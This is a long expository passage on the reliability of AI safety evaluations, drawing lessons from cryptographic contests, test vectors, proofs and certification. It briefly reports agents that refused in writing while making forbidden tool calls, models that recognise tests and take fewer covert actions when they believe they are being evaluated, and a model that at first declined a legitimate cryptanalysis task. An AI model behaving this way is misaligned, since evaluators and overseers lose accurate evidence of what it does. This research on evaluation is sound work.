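Even an accurate count of removed documents doesn't show how much a model learned from the rest. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with every label known for certain, and tried to filter out the Spanish. The filter's effect on the model weakened quickly when even a little Spanish remained. Removing 99% of the documents on a topic may therefore remove much less than 99% of the model's ability in that topic.

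Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if developers lower its threshold so that it removes more text and have enough computing power for training, although this also removes more useful material. They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, whereas Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. That expectation relies on research into deliberately malicious documents, so Rathi and Radford's direct measurements are better evidence about ordinary text. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

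Some documents may also teach a skill without mentioning the topic. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for medical content, which only approximates the text that makes a model better at medicine. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found a related problem in image generators, which produced unsafe images even after training on a collection that one classifier had rated 0% unsafe. The same thing happened when the researchers rebuilt the collection using stricter and different definitions of "safe" and retrained the models from scratch. Further training on only safe images then increased the rate of unsafe images in every version they tested.

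### What a claim about a filter should include

A sound claim about a filter names the population of documents it covers and gives results from an independent sample of that population. It also reports the filter's miss rate, how much material the filter wrongly removes, and how filtering affects the trained model. The table applies this standard to the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* and to the filter in *DETER* without the added suppression.

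| Part of the claim | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Population | English web documents and a smaller final set | Educational web pages |
| Sample | Papers, AI rewrites, and web documents the list had already flagged | Random web pages, labelled by an AI model |
| Miss rate in the sample | 2% | 1% |
| Removed documents that were off target | 56% | 55% |
| Effect on the model | Chance-level answers when it can't see the options, but it can use supplied text | Worse at medicine, until an attacker fine-tunes it on 0.10 million tokens |

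Glarou and Jaggi's miss rate is more reliable because they started from a random sample. It still depends on the AI model that labelled the pages, since a medical page that the model overlooked does not count as a miss. On 300 pages that they labelled by hand, the model's F1 score was 0.89. F1 counts both overlooked medical pages and pages wrongly labelled as medical, without separating them, so the true miss rate could be well above 1%.

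## Audits of evaluation software

The program that turns a filter's outputs into a percentage also affects the result, as unreadable verdicts from the guard model Granite showed. Every evaluation harness needs a rule for handling unreadable verdicts, and anyone who borrows a harness also adopts its rule.

### Three scores for one test

Suppose a safety test has 100 tasks, and a model passes a task by refusing a harmful request. The model passes 60 tasks and fails 25. The other 15 crash because of a faulty connection, so nobody knows what the model would have done.

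| Treatment of the 15 crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60/85 | 70.6% |
| Count them as passes | 75/100 | 75% |

A harness counts a crash as a pass if it searches each answer for harmful content and finds none in an empty one. Leaving the crashes out assumes that the 15 crashed tasks would have passed at the same rate as the other 85. This may be wrong, since long tasks have more chances to crash and may also be harder. The best solution is to rerun the 15 tasks. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report a range from 60%, if all 15 would have failed, to 75%, if all 15 would have passed.

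Whether crashes count as failures can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model passes 64 tasks and crashes on two. It scores 64% to the first model's 60% if crashes count as failures, but 65.3% to the first model's 70.6% if the evaluator leaves them out. On a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score indicates more danger, counting crashes as failures can make a model look safer than it is.

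### What 50 repositories do with failed runs

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined how 50 popular code repositories handle failed runs. The repositories contain harnesses, benchmarks and training programs, and each computes a number that a research paper might cite. They picked one fixed version of each repository in April 2026 and looked for code that hides failures. They recorded the lines behind each verdict so that others could check it.

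None of the 50 tools shows the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. According to the paper, 11 include serious failures in the score, 31 drop failures without showing how many, and 9 log them elsewhere. These add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals handles failures in two ways and is counted twice.

The team graded the repositories by how badly a hidden failure could mislead a reader, so the three descriptions fit the code only loosely. The coding tool aider is among the 31, but it keeps crashed runs in the total and counts them as failures. VisualWebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, is among the 11, but it drops a task when it can't read the judge's reply. The split is therefore better evidence of how hard failures are to see than of how each program handles them.

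Some of these choices could easily distort a safety test. For example, lighteval, a harness from the AI company Hugging Face, can receive an empty answer if the content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocks a request, and it scores that answer as wrong. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the model would appear to lack that knowledge because of a filter that isn't part of the model.

Programs also differ in how they handle unreadable verdicts from an AI judge. OpenAI Evals gives some of the affected answers the lowest available score. FastChat, which computes scores for the chatbot test MT-Bench, leaves them out of the average. If one model's answers get more unreadable verdicts than other models' answers, either rule can change that model's rank. FastChat's results don't include the number of unreadable verdicts, so readers can't use them to check whether one model had more.

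Inspect AI, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, came closer to good practice than most. By default, it shows errors on individual items. But evaluators often use a setting that lets a test continue after errors, and the program then doesn't report how many failures of each kind occurred.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category, not at random, and left out projects that rely on another repository to compute their scores. Most of the 50 deal with coding, tool use or training, so the audit can't show how common these problems are in safety testing.

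### How much the scoring rule matters

The same team rescored saved outputs from public tests under different rules, without running any model. The table gives the largest change in each case.

| Test | What the team varied | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) and GPQA (science questions) | Code that runs the tests or extracts the answers | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or an AI judge | 4.2 |
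| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | Final state of the database or list of tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

The 20.9-point difference comes from two definitions of a pass, not from a software fault. 34.2% of competition entries pass if they only have to beat the median, but 13.3% pass if they need a gold medal. A reader who sees only "pass rate" wouldn't know which standard applied.

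Changing the scoring rule in τ-bench reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result is more troubling because both rules sound reasonable. An agent might reach the right final state by an unexpected route, or make the expected calls and still leave something wrong.

A real case resembles the example with 15 crashes. The coding agents SWE-agent and Agentless both ran SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, compared with four for Agentless. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as failures therefore accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15.6-point lead.

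Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in reporting rules: 22 in success rates, nine in costs or token counts, and six in timing. The paper classifies only five of the 37 as cases where programs score the same output, although its abstract describes them all as differences for "fixed evidence". Four of those five concern costs or tokens. The fifth compares SWE-agent with Agentless, although the two wrote different code. The list is good evidence that programs use one name for different quantities, but the re-scored outputs are better evidence of how much a rule alone can change a success rate.

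One of the 37 caused a public argument in 2023. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains why Meta's LLaMA-65B scored lower on the company's leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the model scored 63.7% with Stanford's HELM program, 63.6% with the original code from Berkeley, and 48.8% with the leaderboard's software, a harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI.

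The prompts differed by only a few words, such as whether "Choices:" came before the options, but the scoring differed more. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM required the model to produce the correct letter, so the model lost the point if some other word was more likely. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

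The harness shifted different models' scores by different amounts, so no fixed correction would have solved the problem. LLaMA-30B scored about 13 points lower on the harness than with the Berkeley code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3 points lower and moved ahead as a result. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored 7 points higher. EleutherAI's harness later adopted a method closer to the original, so scores from different versions of the harness can also differ.

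Saved records can reveal harm that a score missed. GAP, a safety benchmark for agents, labels an agent's written reply and its tool use separately. Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 cases with a safe written reply and found that the agent had also made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them, or 21%. A harness that checks only the text would pass all 1,002, including 997 in which the agent refused the request in writing while carrying out a forbidden action.

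The team proposes that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each score. The card would contain a record of every run (including failures), the scoring rule and its version, and a list of what the score leaves out. Other people could then apply a different rule without paying to run the model again. A developer could withhold dangerous text and note the omission on the card. She could still choose the most flattering rule for the headline score, but readers could see how much that choice affected the score.

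### An audit with faults of its own

Code that checks a benchmark can be as unreliable as code that runs one. For *Auditing the Audit*, three researchers tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks. They altered every item's format, its wording and, separately, its meaning. They expected a good test to react strongly to a change in meaning and hardly at all to the other changes, so they calculated

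effect of changed meaning / larger effect of changed format or wording.

To avoid dividing by zero, the code set the ratio's denominator to at least 0.01, which meant a bug could inflate the ratio. Suppose changing the meaning has an effect of 0.8, and the larger of the effects of changing the format and the wording is 0.1. The ratio is then 8. If a bug stops the format and wording changes from reaching the model, their effects drop to zero, and the code divides by 0.01 instead. The ratio rises to 80, which makes the benchmark look ten times better even though part of the test didn't run.

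The researchers' code had a bug of this kind. One alteration changed the style of the answer labels and stored the new style in a data field. The team updated their older prompt-building code to read that field but forgot to update the newer scoring code, which built its own prompts in a separate file. On TruthfulQA and the social-bias test BBQ, none of the format changes reached the scoring code. A check against the older code found that only 0.2% of the changes on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ had no effect.

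The check gave correct results, but it tested code that no longer produced the scores. Similarly, Juniper's second random number generator never ran by default. To catch either fault, a tester would have to examine the final output.

Another mistake made a bad result look excellent. The Mistral model scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one. The code had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. In another case, the program could parse only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest as wrong. A format change that made the answers easier to parse would therefore have looked like a change in truthfulness.

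The team introduced one fault while repairing the alteration that was never read. For ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, they switched to comparing how likely the model was to answer with each of two labels. The code retrieved only the 50 most likely next tokens, and on most items neither label was among them. It then used a default answer, so the measured effect of changes in format and wording was exactly zero. The researchers noticed the fault only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual answers. After all the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

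They propose six checks, which they call a gate, that an audit should pass before anyone treats its result as confirmed.

| Check | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations reach the scoring code | Fewer than 20% arrive unchanged, and any program that extracts answers from text can read at least 95% | Partly in place |
| The model beats a trivial strategy | Its original score is at least two standard errors above guessing or always choosing the most common answer | In place |
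| The ratio has a meaningful denominator | Changed format or wording has an effect of at least 0.02 | In place |
| Error margins keep pairs together | Each original item stays with its altered versions in the calculation | In place |
| The expected reaction is explicit | The audit states whether a good model should change its answer | Proposed |
| Repairs don't add faults | Someone inspects the new outputs and adds a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

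The fifth check matters for BBQ, where a fair model should give the same answer when one social group in the question is replaced with another. The ratio would count that consistency against the benchmark. The first check's 20% limit is generous, since the audit could still pass if one alteration in six went unread. The researchers describe the thresholds as engineering choices and don't claim they are optimal.

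Two of the six checks were only proposals, so no result could pass all six. Both models' results on TruthfulQA passed the other four, but the numbers look odd. The models got 48.5% and 52% of the original items right, yet changing the meaning had an effect of 1.000 for both, so every alteration made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Code that reversed the answer key while the model kept giving the same answers would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the high ratios are weak evidence of how the models responded, and the checks in place did not catch the problem. The paper warns that the ratio measures only the size of a change, not whether it goes in the right direction.

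The researchers also want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the wrong number readers would have seen and how much the fix changed it. They describe their work as a single case study of two small models, and say other teams can adopt the log without the gate.

### Errors and tampering

Nothing suggests that anyone planted these faults. But an attacker could deliberately change evaluation software and would have reason to hide the change from the usual tests, as the intruders at Juniper did.

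In 2026 attackers compromised several packages that AI developers use. One was LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models in the same way, which both lighteval and the coding agent mini-swe-agent can use. *Security Update* (LiteLLM, 2026) describes two malicious versions that were available for about 40 minutes in March. The project then strengthened its defences, but on October 21 its own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, as LiteLLM later wrote. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people downloaded this version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before it was removed. The malware stole passwords and access keys. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did this with code that runs when Python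 starts. It could therefore affect programs that never used LiteLLM. Attackers also published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar attack in November. Neither Martin nor LiteLLM mentions any change to evaluation scores.

An audit of LiteLLM's public source code would have missed the March attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and the source code stayed clean. The digital signature in October did not protect users either, because it showed only that the release came from LiteLLM's system, which it did. Evaluators can reduce the risk by specifying the exact version of every package they install and checking that the files match the ones someone audited. Users of LiteLLM's official container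 image escaped the March attack because the image specified exact package versions.

### From a fault to a changed finding

Reading code can show what a program does when a run fails, but not how often runs fail. If a share c of runs crash and the model passes a share p of the rest, leaving the crashes out instead of counting them as failures raises the score by

p × c.

In the example with 15 crashes, the rule changes the score by 0.706 × 0.15, or 10.6 percentage points. If only 1% of runs crash, it changes the score by 0.7 points, which would rarely alter a conclusion.

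To estimate how many published safety findings are wrong for this reason, researchers would therefore need the crash rate behind each one, which none of the 50 repositories shows beside its score. Someone could still count the crashes and rescore the runs if the full records were kept. If only the final percentage remains, they would have to repeat the test, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

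## Open attack, explained constants and test vectors: which technical checks transfer

Saved records help people find a fault after others have relied on the result. Cryptographers also look for faults before they adopt a design. They hold public contests, ask where constants came from, run code on deliberately bad inputs and have computers check proofs.

### Contests before adoption

In a cryptographic contest, designers publish every detail of their methods, and outsiders spend years trying to break them. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) this way, accepting 15 designs in 1998 and picking the winner in 2000. A similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand future quantum computers, began in 2016 and led to three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Designers can publish everything because security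 depends on a key, a secret number that users can replace. Infineon kept its method for generating primes secret, and an open contest would probably have exposed the pattern behind ROCA.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys based on a 2011 design, survived much longer than it should have. NIST moved it to the contest's fourth round on July 5, 2022, and by July 30 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted an attack. *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a message from Doge Protocol (2022), reports that the attack took about 62 minutes on one processor core for the lowest security level. The highest level took about 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022).

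Reviewers had the necessary mathematics all along, but for eleven years nobody connected it with the standard version of SIDH. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* quotes the attackers as saying that they built on a theorem from 1997. In a later talk, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed earlier attacks that had hinted at trouble, all on variants of the design, such as versions with unbalanced parameters.

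HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review when an AI model found a much faster attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview did this in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, supervised by someone who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not determined whether HAWK contained one that could be found that way, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

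Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, but they would have to be twice as long to give the promised security, which removes much of the design's appeal. *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, by qtonicquantum, reports that HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the method 17 hours after the public announcement in July. NIST had standardised neither SIKE nor HAWK, so the contests worked as intended. But until shortly before each attack, years of review had made the design look safer than it was.

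Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a method. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers try to break versions with fewer. The AI model Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is useless in practice, but such results help researchers judge how much safety margin the full ten rounds leave. The model at first declined to try, writing that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence", which illustrates how a reputation for surviving scrutiny can discourage further scrutiny.

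An AI developer could hold a contest to break a new guard model or agent defence before putting it into products. Nasr and colleagues ran theirs after the developers had published their defences. Testing weakened versions would also be useful. Suppose a product has a prompt filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter. If attackers can get past any two of these in an afternoon, but fail to get past all three in a month, the developer knows that the full system has only a small safety margin.

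### Constants with an explanation

Nobody outside the NSA knows how the constants in Dual EC were generated. Cryptographers try to avoid such doubts by generating constants in a way that others can check. One method uses a hash function, a program that turns any input into a random-looking number and is impractical to reverse. The designer of an elliptic curve publishes a starting value, called the seed, and anyone can confirm that hashing it gives the curve's constant. NIST's standard curves come with such seeds.

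This check does not show that the designer picked the seed at random. If she secretly knew of a weakness in some curves, she could try seeds until one produced a weak curve. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed how little computation this would take. As a harmless stand-in for a weakness, they looked for constants that begin with BADA55EC when written in base 16, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits. About one constant in 4.3 billion does so by chance. Using a cluster of 41 graphics cards, they found a 256-bit curve with such a constant within seven hours, and it also passed the public security criteria.

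The German consortium Brainpool tried to remove this freedom by taking its seeds from the digits of π and e. But a designer must still choose the number, the hash function and the way to count from one seed to the next. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations of Brainpool's procedure could produce millions of different curves. They took the seed for one of their own curves from cos(1), justified on the SafeCurves site by the fact that Brainpool had already used π and e and an older hash function had used sin(1). The curve's constant contained BADA55. When a critic objected that cos(1) was arbitrary compared with π and e, the BADA55 Research Team made another curve from e, and its constant also contained BADA55.

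The team described this as a one-in-a-million property. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, put it nearer to 1 in 130,000, since the digits did not come at the start of the constant. He agreed that the important point was how much freedom remained. Bernstein and Lange's *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives a formula for this. If each curve has a probability ε of being weak, and the designer can choose among N curves, the chance that she finds a weak one is

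1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

assuming the curves are independent. With a one-in-a-million weakness and 100,000 curves, this is about 9.5%. The demonstration is not evidence that NIST or Brainpool rigged anything.

When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it did not produce any of Brainpool's published curves shorter than 512 bits. A later Brainpool document gives a slightly different procedure that does. The original procedure dated from 2005, and the team could find no earlier mention of the mismatch. Brainpool had explained its constants so that anyone could verify them, but apparently nobody had checked them, or nobody had reported the result.

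The AI counterpart would be a record of how an evaluator chose the test items, the judge, the number of tries and the score that counts as harmful. If there were 20 reasonable ways to set up a test, each might have a 5% chance of making an unsafe model look acceptable. An evaluator who tried all 20 and reported only the best result would then have a 64% chance of a misleading pass, assuming the results were independent. Real setups share many prompts, so the true chance would be lower. An honest evaluator could make this mistake, because changing the judge after a strange result can feel like fixing a bug in the test.

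A useful record would therefore include the options the evaluator rejected, and she would have to write it before seeing any results. To leave herself even less choice, she could fix a large pool of prompts and then use a public lottery draw to select from it. The draw would not help if she had filled the pool with easy prompts, so she must also record where the pool came from.

### Bad inputs with known answers

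A test vector is an input paired with its correct output, as in Juniper's known-answer tests. Some of the most useful test vectors have inputs that no honest user would send.

The small key exchange with the prime 23 shows why. Two computers with the secrets 6 and 15 exchange the numbers 8 and 19 and both arrive at 2, so an ordinary test passes. If an attacker on the line replaces both numbers with 1, both computers arrive at the "secret" 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1, and the attacker knows it too. Correct software refuses to accept a 1, and the easiest way to test whether a program does so is to send it a 1.

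*Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) describes a large collection of such tests, built by a Google team that read decades of research and turned most known attacks into tests. The first 80 or so uncovered more than 40 security bugs, some of which let an attacker recover private keys from widely used software. Bleichenbacher and Duong warned that passing the tests shows only that a library is safe from the attacks in the collection. The 2016 tests could not have checked for ROCA's pattern, because nobody had yet worked it out.

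Volunteers now maintain the collection, which has grown to cover the new post-quantum standards. Packagist's *c2sp/wycheproof* explains that the project no longer tests other people's libraries, because such testing finds a flaw only after a library's developers have added it and perhaps released it. The maintainers instead ask developers to run the vectors themselves whenever they change their code.

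The AI safety equivalent would be a set of planted faults with known correct results. Some cases could come from the faults described in earlier sections.

| Part under test | Planted case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A refusal that repeats the harmful request | Harmless |
| Judge | Working harmful instructions after a long disclaimer | Harmful |
| Guard model | A plainly harmful request in a simple cipher | Blocked |
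| Training-data filter | A document on the target topic with none of the usual keywords | Removed |
| Harness | A run that crashes halfway | Reported as a crash |
| Harness | An altered prompt that should reverse every answer | A large change in the score |

The last case would have caught the fault in *Auditing the Audit* where changes to the format never reached the scoring code. A harness is ordinary software, so its developers can copy Wycheproof's approach almost unchanged and require a perfect result. Judges and filters make mistakes even when they work as intended, and a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so evaluators would have to run each case several times and decide beforehand how many errors to accept. Even a judge that recognises all 60 planted harmful answers could miss up to about 5% of similar ones, and evaluators would learn little from the result about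 kinds of harm that nobody planted.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. This catches mistakes that people overlook. In April, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a fast quantum method for problems that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. About a week later, other researchers found an error in the ninth step that invalidated the claim. A proof checker would have rejected that step immediately.

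But even a flawless proof relies on its assumptions. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a method efficiently could also solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. Researchers can then concentrate on that one problem instead of examining every method separately. How hard the problem is remains an open question, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. If it turns out to be easy, every proof that relied on it loses its value at once.

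On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein discusses a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem called ring-LWE. Its proof assumes that certain problems are hard on ideal lattices, a highly structured type of lattice. Bernstein writes that no expert would advocate relying on that assumption after the attacks of recent years. He has helped design competing methods, so he has a stake in the argument.

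A more drastic case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science assume and that OpenAI has refuted. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions that researchers have since used the refutation in attacks on structured lattices. Proofs that assume the hypothesis are still logically valid, but they no longer support their conclusions.

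A proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what its author says it means. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo warns that formal correctness does not make a theorem equivalent to every published claim about it. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with each published claim.

In AI safety, proofs can cover the ordinary code around a model. A developer might prove that a harness counts every run exactly once, or that an agent's software never makes a payment without the user's approval. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested is simple enough that a developer could prove it blocks every exact copy of an access code, though the proof would not cover encoded copies. Nobody can write "the model never gives harmful help" as a formula, so that property cannot be proved.

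### The lattice assumption, tested in public

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of tasks such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. In two dimensions anyone can do this by eye, but with enough dimensions the best known methods would take far too long. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make the methods more efficient.

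Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the patterns in structured lattices, treating these lattices as if they were as hard to break as generic ones. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, so many people depend on the patterns not helping an attacker.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers, with formal proofs in Lean, that tested this assumption. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the patterns in one family of structured lattices. Each lattice in the family consists of a number of structured components of size n. For a fixed number of components, CIRG gives the algorithm's running time as

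n^O(log n).

The O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1 and the logarithm used base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Larger components therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The attack does not threaten current keys. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The simplified calculation above omits the main obstacle, which is that the number of operations required also grows very steeply with the number of components. The new algorithm has its advantage as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels.

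The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson first commented on the paper when little more than its title was public. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that, if the result was correct, the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although he understood that the attack was impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the update he added after reading the paper. In it, he wrote that the effect on actual encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the overhead of extra components. His first post did not include this condition, which was the most important one.

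Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in them. The statements are compatible, since an attack that is useless today can still make a better one more likely. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and building systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly.

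This public test worked well partly because some of CIRG's members had received the results two weeks before publication, so an outside assessment came out on the same day. The assumption was also precise enough for Ryan to name the affected standards a day later. If someone found a serious flaw in a popular AI judge, nobody could list the affected safety claims that quickly.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured methods are secure. It asks AI companies to report "what they tried, which systems resisted attack", and how much effort they spent on each. Such reports would reduce the bias towards publishing successful attacks. AI developers could report failed attacks on guard models in the same way.

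Some re-testing happens in private. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes other discoveries that AI companies have disclosed to the US government and that affect cryptography already in use. The government has not said which methods they weaken. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies shut down AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. Secrecy may give engineers time to replace weak methods, but outsiders can't check an assumption if they don't know which one failed.

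### Agreeing on what counts as a break

Anthropic could check its attack on HAWK by running it and seeing whether it recovered the secret key. Some cryptographic results are harder to check. Mythos Preview found its attack on seven-round AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. They at least agreed on what would make the attack correct, whereas people who label answers as harmful often disagree about what makes a label correct.

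Contests transfer easily where organisers can plant a clear target, such as an access code that a chatbot must keep secret or a payment that an agent must not make. For a contest about harmful help, the organisers would have to publish a definition of harmful help with examples, pay people to read the winning entries, and set up a procedure for disputes, since a prize gives contestants a reason to argue that a vague answer counts. Tests that use planted faults need fewer changes because their makers can choose clear cases, though a judge that passes may still do badly on borderline ones.

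### Openness and training data

Knowing the design of AES does not help an attacker much without the key. A guard model has no key, so if its developer publishes it, an attacker can try millions of prompts on her own computer. Outsiders should still attack the model before release, but the developer may have good reason to give them supervised access instead of a copy.

Later models can learn the answers to published test items in training, as SWE-bench Verified showed. A fixed, public set of prompts therefore will not last as a test, however carefully its makers explained their choices. Developers can still publish the scoring code, the definitions and the method for writing items, then use fresh items each time. Planted faults for testing judges and guard models also need to be fresh, because those models can learn published examples. Planted faults for testing a harness can stay public,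 since ordinary code does not learn from them.

Keeping the items secret makes it harder for outsiders to check that nobody replaced them after seeing the results. The evaluator can help by publishing a hash of the test file before the test and later showing the file to an auditor, who can confirm that it gives the same hash. The file must be impossible to guess. In the lattice story, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title before Anthropic's announcement so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

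### Models that change and models that notice

AES has not changed since 2001, so every correct implementation should still pass an old test vector. AI developers replace models every few months and may change a system prompt overnight, so a contest result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Planted faults transfer best to these changing systems because a developer can run them automatically after every change, as Wycheproof's maintainers advise. A record of how someone chose the test items also stays accurate, though the items may become too easy. A proof about the surrounding code holds until someone changes that code.

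Cryptographic software normally does the same calculation whether or not someone is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did better on agents' tasks than on chats. Newer models may well score higher.

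Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it does. OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, when their written reasoning described the situation as a test. A low rate of bad behaviour in an obvious test may therefore underestimate the rate in real use.

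Contests and planted faults both need changes to handle this. Evaluators can base test cases on real conversations and mix them with ordinary traffic. They can also repeat Needham and colleagues' measurement on their own material by asking the model to separate their test cases from real ones. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the model can't tell them apart, unless it was hiding what it had noticed. A restriction in ordinary code avoids the problem, because software that blocks every unapproved payment does so whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

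## Independent examiners, certificates and expiry dates: which institutional checks transfer

Smartcard buyers can't run these checks themselves, so they rely on a laboratory to run them. Common Criteria, the scheme that certified the chips affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK, has organised this work for more than 25 years. AI companies only began to let outside examiners work inside their offices in autumn 2026, so Common Criteria has a much longer record of mistakes to learn from.

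### How certification divides the work

The vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product, the security it promises and the conditions in which people will use it. An accredited laboratory tests the product against that document. A national body, such as Germany's BSI, then uses the laboratory's findings to decide whether to issue a certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that certification costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

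Because the laboratory checks only the claims in the security target, a vendor can make the test easier by claiming less. For example, the report behind a Norwegian certificate for a network camera says that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. So the laboratory probably never attacked the network interface, which many buyers would consider the main risk.

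Vendors can also skip work that an earlier evaluation covered. The passport application described earlier runs on a card's operating system, which runs on a chip. One laboratory evaluates the chip, a second checks that the operating system uses the chip according to its instructions, and a third checks that the application uses the operating system correctly. The passport relies on all three certificates, but only the first laboratory had reason to check how the chip picks its RSA primes. If that laboratory accepted a wrong claim, the other two would pass it on without making a mistake themselves. Many of the 77 certified products that depended on a chip with the ROCA library were probably in this position.

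Checks that a component is used correctly can also fail. In 2019 researchers published Minerva, a group of timing attacks, one of which worked on the Athena IDProtect, a certified smartcard. The card relied on a separately certified software library with two sets of elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's security target, the fast functions had no protection against an attacker who measures the chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake, and the card was still certified.

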